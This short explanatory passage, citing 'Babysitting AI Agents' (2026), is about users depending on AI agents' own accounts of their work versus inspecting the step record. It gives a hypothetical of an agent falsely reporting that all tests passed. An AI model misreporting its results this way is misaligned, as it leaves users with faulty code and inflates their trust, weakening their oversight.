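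People who use AI agents often learn from the agent itself how well a task went. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users must either rely on the agent's report of its work, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the record of its steps. If an agent wrongly reports that all its tests passed, the user may accept faulty code and also count the task as a success when deciding how much to trust the agent next time.
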